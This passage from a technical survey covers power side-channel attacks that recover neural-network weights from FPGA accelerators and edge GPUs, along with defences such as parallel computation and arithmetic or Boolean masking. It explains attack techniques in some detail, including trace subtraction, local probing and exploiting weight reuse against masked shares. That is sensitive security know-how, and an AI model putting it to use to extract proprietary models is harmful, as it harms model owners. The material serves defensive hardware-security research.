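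They then built the array on an FPGA, where they could change the number of elements, and recorded 100,000 traces of the whole chip's power use. The chip ran at 1 MHz, several hundred times slower than a Jetson. Even with one element, they could not use the first product as a target, because the chip loaded the next input at the same moment, which hid the register's power use. So they guessed the first two weights together, testing 65,536 combinations. With one element, about 20,000 traces were enough. With eight or more, the correct guess did not rank first for any element. The result was the same for the eighth sum, even though they assumed that the attacker already knew the seven earlier weights. Weights from a network trained on handwritten digits gave much the same results as random ones.

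The FPGA limit of eight may be due as much to this particular measurement as to parallelism. With a single element, the correct pair reached a correlation of 0.79 and the best wrong guess 0.77, compared with 1 and about 0.2 in the simulation. The gap on the FPGA was so small that it would not take much interference to make the attack fail.

Brosch and colleagues conclude that accelerators with more than 15 such elements don't need masking if an attacker can only measure the power of the whole chip. They explicitly exclude probes that pick up the field of a small part of the chip. They estimate that such a probe could make the attack possible again if it resolves no more than 15 elements, or no more than four under the conditions of their FPGA.

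### Attacks on parallel accelerators

Other FPGA experiments show that attackers can sometimes overcome the obstacle of shared inputs. Many accelerators use a systolic array, a grid of processing elements that pass inputs and partial sums to their neighbours at every clock cycle. In *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*, Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021) attacked two designs with nine elements each. They recovered all nine weights from one of them with 20,000 power traces. From the other, which resembles Google's TPU, they recovered six weights with 50,000 traces and narrowed the remaining three to two possible sets.

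Their main difficulty was the first weight of each sum, for which doubled or halved guesses fit almost equally well. They kept the best few candidates and used the later sums to choose between them. With four candidates, this takes 2,304 guesses for three weights instead of almost 17 million. Brosch and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the fact that the elements in these arrays mostly work on different inputs at any moment.

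*Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (Li, Tiwari and Orshansky, 2021) describes a case where parallelism did hinder an attack, and a way around it. The attack recovered the weights of a single column of three elements after 20,000 traces. In a grid of three columns, it recovered only the last column, even with 460,000 traces. Simulated traces without noise gave the same result, so the cause wasn't a lack of data. The columns received the same inputs, and the bit flips of some elements in different columns were correlated, by up to 0.29.

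The researchers started with the last column, whose weights they could already read. They loaded those weights into an identical device, set all the others to zero, and recorded traces for the same inputs. Subtracting these traces from the originals removed the last column's contribution and exposed the next column. After two rounds, they had recovered all nine weights. They needed no more than 40,000 traces from the target, and in each round they recorded a matching trace from the identical device for each one.

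The interference that protected the grid was therefore predictable, so an attacker can subtract it. Brosch and colleagues didn't try this on their array. It might fail there, because the attacker needs at least one column or element that is readable from the start, and the team found none above eight elements.

Larger commercial designs have resisted attacks better, though not completely. In 2024 Gongye, Luo and colleagues attacked a highly parallel FPGA accelerator running at 320 MHz. According to Brosch and colleagues, Gongye's group recovered filter weights in the first two layers, but only for filters with one input channel and one output channel, and only by setting all inputs except one to zero. With more channels, several weights affect the signal at once, so the attacker has to guess them together or find a probe position that isolates one element.

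### Parallelism as a deliberate countermeasure

A designer can also order the calculations so that shared inputs cause as much interference as possible. Zhu, Lin and Zhou presented such a design in *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* at an FPGA conference in 2025. A convolutional layer has many filters, each producing one output channel. Their original circuit parallelised the work within a filter. The new circuit takes one input value at a time and multiplies it by a weight from each of n filters simultaneously, much like the array in Munich.

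They tested the first layer of three image classifiers on a small FPGA board, in a set-up that imitates a cloud chip shared by several customers. The attack found an average of 97.13 per cent of the weights on the original circuit and 5.46 per cent on the new one. On the new circuit, it still found about 24 per cent of the weights for LeNet-5, whose first layer has only six filters to run in parallel. For VGG-16 and MobileNet, with 8, 16 or 32 filters in parallel, it found fewer than 4.5 per cent, and the correct weight's average rank was between 100 and 130, close to random guessing. The drop in the success rate between six and eight filters fits the FPGA limit that Brosch and colleagues measured.

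Unlike masking, the design needs no random numbers. The paper reports that it can cut resource overhead by 83.64 per cent or improve timing by 83.01 per cent, depending on what the designer optimises. But the paper doesn't make clear whether both figures use masking as the baseline, and it omits the attack's success rate against the masked circuit and the number of traces the attacker had. It also doesn't test a local probe or the subtraction method of Li and colleagues. So the result shows that the rearrangement defeats an ordinary correlation attack, which is a lower standard than masking is designed to meet.

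### Why the GPU attacks worked anyway

A GPU already multiplies each input by several weights at once. In the first layer that Horvath and colleagues attacked in *Kraken*, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies 16 sets of inputs by weights from eight filters, producing 128 results. Multiplying each input by eight weights at once was enough to stop the attack on the Munich FPGA, but all 288 weights of this GPU layer leaked.

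Local probing is part of the explanation, because it lowers N. Removing the Jetson Orin Nano's heat sink exposes the silicon, which is transparent to infrared light. The researchers photographed the chip in infrared to find the streaming multiprocessors, then placed the probe over or near one of the four sub-partitions in one multiprocessor. The chip has 32 active sub-partitions. If all were equally busy and the probe picked up only one, N would fall by a factor of 32, and so would the number of traces needed. In practice, the probe also picks up some activity from neighbouring sub-partitions, so the reduction is smaller.

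Weight reuse also helps, because it raises n. GPU code is fast only if neighbouring threads share data, so the threads of a warp work on the same weights, the same inputs or both. Of the 128 results, 16 depend on the weight under attack, and the attacker predicts them together. The other 112 come from the other seven filters, which share the same inputs, and these results interfere as the other elements do in the Munich array. The attacker therefore effectively faces eight competing weights, which is within the simulated limit of 15 but not the measured limit of eight.

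*BarraCUDA* is harder to reconcile with the Munich results. Its probe sat beside the power supply's capacitors, so it probably picked up activity from much more than one sub-partition. Yet the attack also worked on a dense layer whose 512 neurons all receive the same inputs. Neither paper discusses the conflict. The GPU may not have computed enough of these neurons in the same clock cycle to reach the limit, or it may have processed different inputs at the same time, which would turn much of the interference into ordinary noise.

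Brosch and colleagues also express their limit as the ratio of the useful signal's variance to the variance of everything else, and say that an attack needs an average ratio of at least 0.045. On the Jetson Nano the ratio was about 0.0001, and the attack still worked after millions of traces. The threshold can therefore apply only to interference that varies with the same input as the target, because an attacker can average out unrelated noise.

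### When parallelism would protect a GPU

Suppose a GPU multiplies W different weights by n inputs each in the same clock cycle. Then N = W × n registers change, and an attacker who predicts all n results for one weight gets a correlation of √(n/N) = 1/√W, if the registers are otherwise unrelated. Because this correlation does not depend on n, processing more images at once gives no lasting protection, and it adds moments in each trace that an attacker can combine. The attack gets harder only when the GPU processes more different weights at the same moment. Once more than about 15 of them share their inputs, the correct guess may no longer rank first.

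To rely on parallelism for protection, a developer would have to ensure that well over 15 filters or neurons multiply the same input in the same clock cycle, within the area that a probe can resolve. This is hard to guarantee on an Nvidia GPU. The code can assign different filters to different warps, but the hardware scheduler decides when each warp runs, and Nvidia doesn't document exactly how a Tensor Core adds up its products. The attacker can also move the probe, or practise on an identical module and subtract the weights already recovered.

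Language models may come closer to the favourable case. The GPU uses each weight in an attention layer once per token, which means many times while reading a long prompt but only once while generating a new token for a single user. So n is small during generation, and the GPU multiplies many different weights by the same input. No published experiment has measured whether this makes the weights harder to recover.

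A larger GPU has more multiprocessors, which add noise for an attacker with one distant probe. Against an attacker at close range, the extra multiprocessors mainly raise the cost of equipment, since Horvath and colleagues suggest scanning each one separately and using several probes at once if a large network occupies them all. Running an unrelated program at the same time would add activity that the attacker can't predict. But a small GPU often has no room for a second program while a network is using most of its registers and memory, so it may alternate between the two instead.

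Even where unrelated activity is the main source of noise, the protection grows only in proportion to that activity. For an attack to need 1,000 times as many traces, about 1,000 times as many unrelated registers would have to switch within range of the probe.

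## Masking in theory and its estimated cost on a GPU

Parallel computation only hides a partial sum among other signals, so an attacker can often overcome this with more traces or a better probe. With masking, the device computes only with random shares of each weight, so the partial sum never appears in its registers.

Take a device that works with 8-bit numbers, which wrap around at 256, so that 255 + 1 gives 0. To mask a weight of 5, the device draws a random share, say 200, and subtracts it from the weight. The result, −195, wraps to 61. The shares 200 and 61 add up to 261, which wraps back to 5. If the input is 7, the device multiplies it by each share:

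7 × 200 = 1,400, which wraps to 120

7 × 61 = 427, which wraps to 171

The two products add up to 291, which wraps to 35, the same as 7 × 5. At the next inference the random share might be 13. The other share would then be 248 and the products 91 and 200, which again add up to 291 and wrap to 35.

The device stores the two products separately, so no register holds the 35 that an attacker would predict after correctly guessing that the weight is 5. Each share takes all 256 values equally often, whatever the weight.

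Cryptographers call this additive or arithmetic masking. Boolean masking combines the shares with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the bits of two numbers differ. A weight of 5 could become 200 and 205, which differ only in the bits that are 1 in 5. Arithmetic shares suit additions and multiplications, which make up most of a network, while Boolean shares suit operations on single bits, such as reading a sign. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) used Boolean masking for an entire small network in hardware. Every addition had to be built from single-bit operations, with three masked AND gates per bit. This is practical in a custom circuit but awkward on a GPU, whose adders work on whole numbers rather than single bits.

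### What a first-order proof guarantees

Proofs about masking mostly use the probing model, which Ishai, Sahai and Wagner introduced in 2003. In this model, an attacker can place t probes inside the calculation, and each probe reads one intermediate value without noise. The calculation is secure at order t if no set of t readings reveals anything about the secret. The example above is secure at first order because a single probe reads only one of the values 200, 61, 120 and 171, each of which changes at random from one inference to the next. Two probes, one on each share, reveal the weight.

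A proof of first-order security shows that someone who doesn't know the secret could perfectly simulate each intermediate value. A random number generator can simulate a share of the weight, for example, because a single share has the same distribution as a random number. If the power signal at each moment depends on only one intermediate value, its average is then the same for every possible weight. A first-order attack will therefore fail however many traces the attacker collects, which noise and parallelism can't guarantee.

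The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the device. One is that the random shares are uniform and fresh. If the generator produced 200 every time, the other share would always be 61, and an attacker could recover both shares separately and add them.

The other assumption, independent leakage, is harder to satisfy. It requires that the signal never depends on both shares of a secret at once. Suppose a device stores one Boolean share of the weight 5, 200, in a register and then overwrites it with the other share, 205. The bits that flip are the 1 bits of the weight, so two bits flip whatever random number the device drew. Arithmetic shares leak in a similar way, because the last bits of the two shares differ exactly when the weight is odd. The attacks on the Jetson modules exploited this kind of signal.

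*Rosita* (2019), which presents a tool that automatically repairs masked cipher code, identifies unintended interactions between values inside the processor as one of the most common reasons masked code leaks in practice.

### A masked layer, step by step

In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (2022), Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues built masked operations, which they call gadgets, for ordinary neural networks and proved each one secure against a single probe. The gadgets mask a layer's inputs as well as its weights. From the second layer on, the inputs are computed using secret weights, so leaving them unmasked would give the attacker values to predict.

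A layer starts with the weighted sum. With the weight in shares w₀ and w₁ and the input in shares x₀ and x₁, the product expands to

(w₀ + w₁)(x₀ + x₁) = w₀x₀ + w₀x₁ + w₁x₀ + w₁x₁

The gadget therefore needs four multiplications for each one in the unmasked network. It keeps two running totals and adds two of the four products to each. Before adding any products, it sets one total to a random number r and the other to −r. Without this step, a total such as w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ would depend on both shares of the weight, so a single probe on it could reveal information about the weight. One random number is enough for the whole sum, however many inputs the neuron has.

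The gadgets represent fractions as fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed number of binary places. Multiplying two of them doubles the number of places, so the device has to drop the surplus bits afterwards. Dropping them from each share separately can give the wrong result. In 8-bit arithmetic, which wraps at 256, the shares 76 and 200 add up to 20. Dropping two bits means dividing by 4, so the result should be 5, but dividing each share gives 19 + 50 = 69. The gadget instead treats the second share as a negative number. 200 is equivalent to −56, which becomes −14 when divided by 4, and 19 − 14 = 5.

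This trick sometimes fails. If the shares are 12 and 8, the gadget computes 3 − 62 = −59, which is badly wrong. It fails only when the two shares add up without wrapping, which is rare if the numbers are small compared with the range of the shares. Athanasiou and colleagues used 32-bit shares for values of about 16 bits, which limits large errors to about one in 33,000 operations. Their test networks classified handwritten digits, and accuracy changed by between −0.33 and +0.19 percentage points. A network that computes a million neuron outputs per image, with one such operation for each, could produce about 30 large errors per image.

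After adding the bias, also in shares, the device applies the activation function. For ReLU, it needs the sign of a number that it holds only as shares. The sign depends on the top bits of the shares and on whether adding their lower bits produces a carry. For example, the shares 200 and 61 stand for 5, while 200 and 50 stand for 250, which is −6 as a signed 8-bit number. The top bits of the shares are 1 and 0 in both cases, but only the first pair produces a carry from the lower bits.

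The gadget therefore converts the arithmetic shares to Boolean ones, where the top bit of the secret is the XOR of the shares' top bits. For 32-bit numbers, the conversion loops 31 times. The gadget then converts the sign bit back to arithmetic shares and multiplies it by the original number, which leaves either that number or zero. According to the paper's operation counts, a masked ReLU takes 174 elementary operations and five random numbers, compared with two operations for an unmasked one. In a dense neuron with 784 inputs, this adds less than 3 per cent to the computation for the masked sum. For a 3 × 3 filter on a single input channel, the masked ReLU takes more than twice as much computation as the sum.

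Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, uses the sign of their differences and needs 27 random numbers for every four values. Argmax, the final choice of the class with the highest score, also depends on comparisons. In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead extracted the sign with lookup tables. They reported a 42 per cent performance improvement over the gadgets of Athanasiou and colleagues on a network with one-bit weights. They also removed gadgets that had reduced accuracy.

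### Why secure pieces may not make a secure whole

Joining two secure gadgets can create a leak. For example, a device might split a one-bit secret x into Boolean shares x₀ and x₁, then feed the same shares into both inputs of a masked multiplication. One of the four products it computes is x₀x₁. If the secret is 1, exactly one share is 1, so this product is always 0. If the secret is 0, the shares are equal, so the product is 1 half the time. A single probe on this product can distinguish the two cases, even though the multiplication gadget is perfectly secure when its inputs have independent shares.

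ReLU has this problem because it multiplies a number by its own sign. Athanasiou and colleagues therefore proved their gadgets secure under a stricter definition, strong non-interference, which requires, among other things, that a gadget's output shares reveal nothing about its input shares. The masked addition achieves this by first subtracting a new random number from one share and adding it to the other. Gadgets with this property remain secure against one probe when chained together, so the proof extends to networks of any depth.

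The researchers also tested a masked network on a microcontroller with a 168 MHz ARM Cortex-M4 processor. TVLA found strong leakage in 100,000 traces when the random numbers were replaced by constants, but none in 1 million traces with proper random numbers. A second-order test, which checks the spread of the signal instead of its average, did find leakage, as expected with only two shares.

The network in this test had two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, for a total of 12 parameters. A separate computer generated the random numbers and split the parameters into shares before sending them to the chip. The test therefore couldn't detect leaks from either step, which a real product would have to perform on the device.

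### The measured slowdown on ordinary processors

Athanasiou and colleagues give the cost of masking as a slowdown by a factor of about 2 to 5. That figure applies to a version that uses a single random share for all the weights in a layer. With a fresh random share for every weight, the slowdown is much greater:

| Network | Unmasked (million cycles) | Fresh share for every weight | One random share per layer |
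|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, hidden layers of 128 and 128 | 1.1 | 33.6 (32×) | 5.8 (5.5×) |
| Dense, hidden layer of 1,000 | 7.0 | 223 (32×) | 38.6 (5.5×) |
| Convolutional, 6 and 16 filters | 6.2 | 50.2 (8.0×) | 21.2 (3.4×) |
| Convolutional, 16 and 32 filters | 58.8 | 239 (4.1×) | 138 (2.4×) |

These measurements come from a desktop Intel processor. A small dense network on the microcontroller slowed down by similar factors, about 30 and 5.6. Most of the difference between the two versions is time spent generating random numbers in software, about 235 cycles per weight. Convolutional networks slow down less because they have fewer weights relative to the amount of computation.

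If all the weights in a layer use the same random share, any single value still looks random, so the proof holds. But the other shares then differ by exactly as much as the weights do. With a common random share of 200, weights of 5 and 9 become 61 and 65. Equal weights have equal shares, so no bits flip when one overwrites the other in a register.

GPU instructions that merge several products make this shortcut riskier. If a developer leaves the first layer's inputs unmasked to save time, an attacker can set two of them to 1 and −1. The merged result is then 61 − 65 = −4, which is the true difference between the weights because the mask cancels out. The gadgets of Athanasiou and colleagues avoid this leak because they mask the inputs too. On a GPU, though, it is safer to base an estimate on a fresh share for every weight.

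### Masking the inputs instead of the weights

Masking only the inputs and activations would require two multiplications instead of four and no random numbers for the weights. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) takes this approach, splitting each pixel a into a random number r and the difference a − r. An attacker who doesn't know r can't predict the product of r and a weight, so the ordinary correlation attack fails.

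The products still carry a trace of the weight, however. Multiplying a uniformly random 8-bit share by 5 gives a uniformly random result, because each of the 256 possible shares leads to a different product. Multiplying it by 6 gives only even numbers. The effect increases with the number of times the weight is divisible by 2:

| Weight | Possible products with a random share | Average number of 1 bits |
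|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker could read this from the average signal at the right moment, without knowing the inputs. All odd weights look alike, so if every 8-bit weight were equally common, the attacker would learn about two of each weight's eight bits. Zero weights stand out most, and their number and position would help someone train an approximate copy.

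Masking the weights avoids this problem. Multiplying a random weight share by an input of 6 also gives an even product, but that reveals only that the input is even, which the attacker already knows.

Both designs also fail if the arithmetic doesn't wrap. In ordinary integer arithmetic, a − r is negative whenever r exceeds a, so its sign depends on the pixel. Dubey and colleagues found a leak through the sign bit in *MaskedNet* and cited it in *BoMaNet* as their reason for switching to Boolean masking. *ModuloNET* instead changes how a network with one-bit weights is built and trained so that the network uses wrapping arithmetic.

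Floating-point numbers pose a similar difficulty, because they don't wrap around and aren't evenly spaced. Near 1,000, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If a device masks a weight of 0.1 with a random share of 1,000, the other share should be −999.9, but the chip rounds it to −1,000, so the shares add up to zero instead of 0.1. A random share between −1 and 1 preserves the weight better, but the other share then averages 0.1 over many inferences, which reveals the weight. A larger random share hides more but loses more precision, and no size gives both exact results and perfectly uniform shares.

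Athanasiou and colleagues used fixed-point numbers for this reason. The FP16 network on the Jetson Nano would need the same conversion before anyone could mask it. An INT8 network already has integer weights, but its FP32 biases would also need converting.

### An estimate for an edge GPU

No one appears to have published measurements of a masked neural network running on a GPU. The closest work is a student project, Yashaswini's *Final Project*, which ran masked additions, logic operations and parts of ciphers in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. It compared their speed on a CPU and a GPU and measured scaling, but it did not measure leakage or include a neural network. The *ARMOR* code was tested only on ordinary x86 processors. The figures in this section are therefore calculated estimates of the overhead on an edge GPU.

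An 8-bit weight needs 32-bit shares. INT8 kernels multiply 8-bit numbers but add the products in a 32-bit register, because a sum of several hundred products of up to 127 × 127 can run into the millions. The shares have to wrap at the same point as this sum, or they won't add up to the right result. Each one-byte weight therefore becomes two shares totaling eight bytes.

The GPU's INT8 units can't multiply a 32-bit share directly, so the program has to split the share into four bytes, multiply each by the input, shift the results into place and add them. Masking with two shares therefore takes eight 8-bit products instead of the one used without masking.

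That count assumes an unmasked input, which is acceptable only in the first layer. In later layers, the input also consists of two 32-bit shares. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 16 byte products, but six of them affect only bits beyond the 32nd, so the program can skip them. Each of the four pairs of shares therefore needs ten products, for a total of 40.

| | Unmasked INT8 | Masked weights, known inputs | Masked weights and inputs |
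|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit products per weight and input | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Memory per weight | 1 byte | 8 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Memory for 5.3 million weights | 5.3 MB | 42 MB | 42 MB |
| Fresh random data for the weights, per inference | none | 21 MB | 21 MB |

Ordinary 32-bit multiplications may be faster for the later layers. Masking then takes four instructions for each product of a weight and an input, while the unmasked code computes four such products with one instruction. If both kinds of instruction take the same time, masking slows the computation by a factor of 16. A camera that analyses 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds per frame, so the unmasked network would have to finish in about 2 milliseconds for the masked version to keep up.

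This estimate is much higher than the factor of 2 to 5 that Athanasiou and colleagues measured, partly because their unmasked networks already used 32-bit numbers. Edge GPUs get much of their speed from narrow number formats, an advantage that masking removes. The estimate also leaves out the sign conversions and the random numbers for the activations.

Masking a network with 5.3 million weights, the size of EfficientNetB0, requires about 21 MB of random data per inference, or roughly 640 MB a second at 30 frames a second. The software generator in the Intel experiment would take about 0.37 seconds on a 3.4 GHz processor core to produce the shares for one inference, which allows fewer than three frames a second.

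A GPU can generate random data much faster by encrypting a counter with a cipher such as AES. *Optimization of Advanced Encryption Standard on Graphics Processing Units* cites a speed of 310 gigabits a second on an RTX 2070, a desktop card, which is about 60 times what the camera needs. An edge GPU that was ten times slower would still spend only about a sixth of its time on random numbers. But a correlation attack could also recover the cipher's secret key. Anyone with the key could calculate all the masks, so the device would have to change the key often, ideally at every inference.

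Memory traffic may be a greater burden. The GPU has to read both shares of every weight, refresh them and write them back, which comes to about 85 MB per inference, or 2.5 GB a second. The unmasked network reads 5.3 MB per inference if it fetches each weight once.

The overhead becomes prohibitive for language models. A model with a billion weights would need 8 GB of memory for the shares, plus 4 GB of fresh random data for every token it generates. Its attention layers also compute exponentials, and the gadgets from Athanasiou and colleagues do not include a masked version of that operation.

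### Keeping the shares apart

A masked GPU kernel would also have to satisfy the assumption of independent leakage, over which the developer has limited control. A Tensor Core instruction can sum 16 products before it writes the result. If two of them are w₀x and w₁x, their sum is the unmasked product wx. To avoid this, the program must use separate instructions for each share.

A masked implementation must also prevent one share from overwriting the other in a register. The CUDA compiler normally assigns values to registers, so a developer would have to inspect the machine code and perhaps edit it by hand. Buffers and wires inside the chip can also combine the shares, even if the registers never do. *Rosita* discusses using emulators, programs that predict a chip's leakage, to find and repair such cases in cipher code. An emulator for a Jetson would need hardware details that Nvidia doesn't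 publish.

### Masking only the first layers

Attackers need to know a layer's inputs to predict its partial sums, so masking only the first few layers might also protect the later ones.

Fresh 32-bit shares for the 9,564 parameters that Horvath and colleagues recovered from two FP16 layers would take 38 kB per inference instead of 21 MB. The saving in computing time would be smaller, because early convolutional layers have few weights but apply them at many positions in the image.

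Masking a single layer probably isn't enough. At the end of the protected part, the device has to add the shares together, which puts the true outputs in a register. An attacker who sets every pixel but one to zero can make a first-layer output depend on just one weight and the bias, and then attack that output. If the second layer is masked too, each visible output depends on many weights from both layers, and the attacker would have to guess them together.

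The scheme offers no protection if the early layers are public. Developers often take the first layers of a published network and retrain only the later ones. Anyone can then calculate the inputs to the secret layers, even if the device masks the public ones. In that case, the device should mask the retrained layers instead.

An attacker may not need to know a layer's inputs. An input and its product with a weight both affect the measured signal, and the way they vary together depends on the weight. On a chip with little noise, an attacker might recover an unmasked weight from this relationship alone. A GPU's noise would make that much harder. Athanasiou and colleagues masked every layer, so their measurements don't establish how well masking only some layers would protect the weights.

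### Second-order attacks and the reuse of weights

With two-share masking, the attacker must use a second-order attack, which combines the signals of both shares and is much more sensitive to noise than a first-order attack. Suppose an attacker who knew each share could predict its signal with a correlation of ρ. If the attacker subtracts each signal's average and multiplies the results, the product's correlation with the best prediction is at most about ρ². The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so masking increases it by a factor of at least 1/ρ².

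On the Jetson Nano, ρ was about 0.01, which makes the factor 10,000. An attack that took 20 million traces would then need 200 billion, which would take about 270 years to collect at 2 million traces a day. Masking also makes existing noise more effective. Doubling the variance of the noise doubles the number of traces needed for a first-order attack but quadruples it for a second-order one. A GPU has many sources of noise, so it should benefit more from masking than a microcontroller.

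Parallelism helps the attacker in one respect. If a processor handles the two shares one after the other, the attacker has to find two matching moments in each trace. A GPU may process both shares at the same time, in different threads. The probe then picks up the sum of their leakage, and the attacker can combine the shares by squaring a single point of the trace.

The reuse of weights may be a more serious weakness. A filter that slides over 112 × 112 positions uses each of its weights 12,544 times in one inference. If the device refreshes the shares only between inferences, all these uses involve the same two shares, w₀ and w₁. With M uses of each share, the attacker can pair each use of w₀ with the corresponding use of w₁ and average the results, which reduces the number of traces needed by a factor of about M. But because the shares stay the same throughout, any use of w₀ can be paired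 with any use of w₁. An attacker who could exploit all M² pairs would reduce the number of traces by a factor of up to M².

| Uses combined (M) | Increase in traces from masking, with M pairs | With all M² pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000× | 10,000× |
| 3 | 3,300× | 1,100× |
| 100 | 100× | none |

The increases are relative to the number of traces needed to attack a single use of an unmasked weight with a correlation of 0.01. With 100 uses of a masked weight, the attacker might need no more traces than that. With several thousand uses, a single trace might contain enough information to estimate each share directly, and masking would provide no protection.

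These are the best cases for the attacker. To combine hundreds of uses, the attacker must locate all of them in every trace, despite the scheduler's irregular timing. Horvath and colleagues combined only three, and the code they attacked was unmasked. The random number that starts each weighted sum also makes the attack harder, provided the device draws a new one for every position of the filter instead of sharing one across the layer.

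A designer can respond by refreshing the shares several times during an inference, but ten refreshes would take 210 MB of random data instead of 21 MB. A third share would force the attacker to combine three signals, which would lower the correlation to about ρ³, but it would also raise the number of share products from four to nine. Making the matching moments hard to find adds less overhead. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) added shuffling to a two-share design and found that it impeded a straightforward second-order attack.

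## Masked inference hardware measured on FPGAs and chips

The most thoroughly tested masked networks run on FPGAs. An FPGA designer decides which register holds each value and in which clock cycle it changes, while a GPU programmer has to accept the circuits that Nvidia built. The FPGA results therefore measure what masking achieves when the designer controls the hardware.

Anuj Dubey, Aydin Aysu and colleagues at North Carolina State University, working with Intel, built most of the prototypes. Their networks are binarised, so every weight and every hidden neuron's output is either +1 or −1. Multiplying a number by such a weight only keeps or flips its sign, so the circuit needs adders but no multipliers. The networks mostly classify handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, so they have 784 inputs.

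### Masked pixels and a hidden sign

In *MaskedNet* (2020), Dubey and colleagues first attacked an unprotected network and then masked it. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ran at 24 MHz on a Kintex-7 FPGA. A tree of adders summed all of a neuron's inputs in parallel, adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. Each register at the second level depended on four one-bit weights, so an attacker had only 16 combinations to try per register.

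The attack on the unprotected design succeeded with 200 traces. Another attack in the paper, on the second level of the adder tree, took 40,000 to 45,000 traces. The 200-trace figure probably refers to the activation function, which turns each finished sum into +1 or −1. If so, parallelism may explain the difference, because hundreds of registers in the tree change at once.

The masked version splits each pixel into two shares and sends them through the same adders one after the other. A first-order attack on it failed with 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack on the activation function succeeded with about 3,700, only 18 times as many as the unprotected design needed.

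This modest gain is roughly what theory predicts for a low-noise circuit. At the paper's confidence level of 99.99 per cent, a correlation must be about 0.28 to be distinguishable from chance after 200 traces. Under the 1/ρ² rule, masking should then multiply the number of traces needed by a factor of at least 13, compared with a factor of 10,000 on the Jetson Nano. The FPGA result supports the rule if both attacks targeted the same operation, but nobody has tested the rule at a GPU's noise level.

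The design also had a known weakness, because the sign of one share depended on the pixel's value. The share was positive 75 per cent of the time for pixels above 128 and 25 per cent of the time for darker ones. Dubey and colleagues computed the sign bit in dual-rail logic to hide it, but could still distinguish the two signs after 40,000 traces.

According to the abstract, masking multiplies latency by 2.8 and area by 2.3. The paper's results table supports the area figure but not the latency figure. The number of clock cycles rose from 3,192 to 7,248, a factor of 2.3, mainly because the adders had to process two shares in turn.

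### Glitches in a correct circuit

Later the same year, *BoMaNet* closed the gap by masking every operation with Boolean shares. Dubey and colleagues then had to handle glitches, which are brief wrong values on a wire while a circuit settles.

To combine two secret bits a and b with AND, a masked gate holds each bit as two shares and computes four products: a₀b₀, a₀b₁, a₁b₀ and a₁b₁. It adds them with XOR, one at a time, to a random bit r, so that every intermediate result looks random. But signals travel along different wires and arrive at different times. If r arrives late, the gate briefly produces

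a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b

Whenever a₀ is 1, which happens half the time, the wire carries the secret bit b for a fraction of a clock cycle. Even in that short time, switching the wire draws power.

The researchers added flip-flops, or one-bit registers, inside each gate to hold signals until the next clock cycle so that they arrive together. As a result, one 20-bit masked addition took 100 cycles. A neuron can't start its next addition until the last one has finished, so processing one neuron at a time would have made the circuit about 100 times slower. Instead, the circuit rotated through 101 neurons and started a new addition every cycle.

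Latency then rose by only 3.5 per cent, but the circuit needed 5.9 times as much logic. An FPGA builds its logic from lookup tables, small memories that each store the results of a simple function. About two thirds of the additional lookup tables stored and routed the partial sums of the 101 unfinished neurons.

On a Spartan-6 FPGA at 24 MHz, a TVLA test with 2 million traces found no first-order leakage except while the circuit was loading the pixels, which are not secret. Recording the traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and each plot of t-values took three days to compute. The researchers estimated that 100 million traces, as others have used to test ciphers, would take about a year.

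In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey and colleagues replaced the adder with a faster one that takes 31 cycles, so the circuit had to keep track of only 32 neurons at a time. They report an "area-delay overhead" of 5.4 times for the old adder and 4.7 times for the new one, but these figures count only lookup tables. With flip-flops included, the circuits need 5.9 and 5.5 times as much logic as the unmasked design.

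They also tried a smaller gate that packs the whole masked AND into one lookup table, with no internal flip-flops. This cut the number of lookup tables in the design by a factor of 2.7, but leakage appeared after 270,000 traces. The two gates compute the same Boolean formula, so a proof based only on the formula would hold for both. The leak came from the order in which signals reached the lookup table.

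In the same study, the researchers added shuffling to resist second-order attacks. The circuit starts each layer at a randomly chosen neuron, continues in the usual order and then returns to the neurons it skipped. This takes 16 more lookup tables and 10 more flip-flops. With 1,024 possible starting points, the researchers expected an attack to need about a million (1,024²) times as many traces.

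Their measurements can't confirm that factor. They report second-order security up to at least 3 million traces with shuffling, but a second-order test of the earlier design without shuffling had also found no leakage in 1 million traces. To detect any second-order leakage, they had to isolate a single masked gate, run 32 copies of it in parallel and slow the clock to 1.5 MHz, after which 500,000 traces were enough.

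### Arithmetic that suits masking

*BoMaNet* is now mainly of historical interest, because *ModuloNET*, published in late 2021, protects the same kind of network with much less logic. Sums in *ModuloNET* wrap around at 2¹⁵, so the device can split numbers into uniform arithmetic shares and add them with ordinary adders. Masking an addition takes one extra adder of 5 to 10 lookup tables, whereas a Boolean-masked adder of the same width takes about 716. The circuit needs Boolean shares only for the activation function and the final comparison of scores.

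Wrapping makes that final comparison harder because a score of −5 becomes 32,763, which is larger than any positive score. The network therefore searches first among scores below half of 2¹⁵, which represent positive numbers, and searches the others only if it finds none.

Developers have to train the network with this arithmetic, which slightly lowers its accuracy. Accuracy fell from 99.04 to 98.77 per cent on handwritten digits and from 88.60 to 87.83 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

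The masked circuit needs 3.1 times as many lookup tables and 4.5 times as many flip-flops as the unmasked one, and takes almost the same number of cycles. The researchers also built a small convolutional network, where masking increased these counts by factors of 1.9 and 4.1. Its lookup-table overhead is lower because its unmasked circuit already needs more control logic, which masking doesn't enlarge much.

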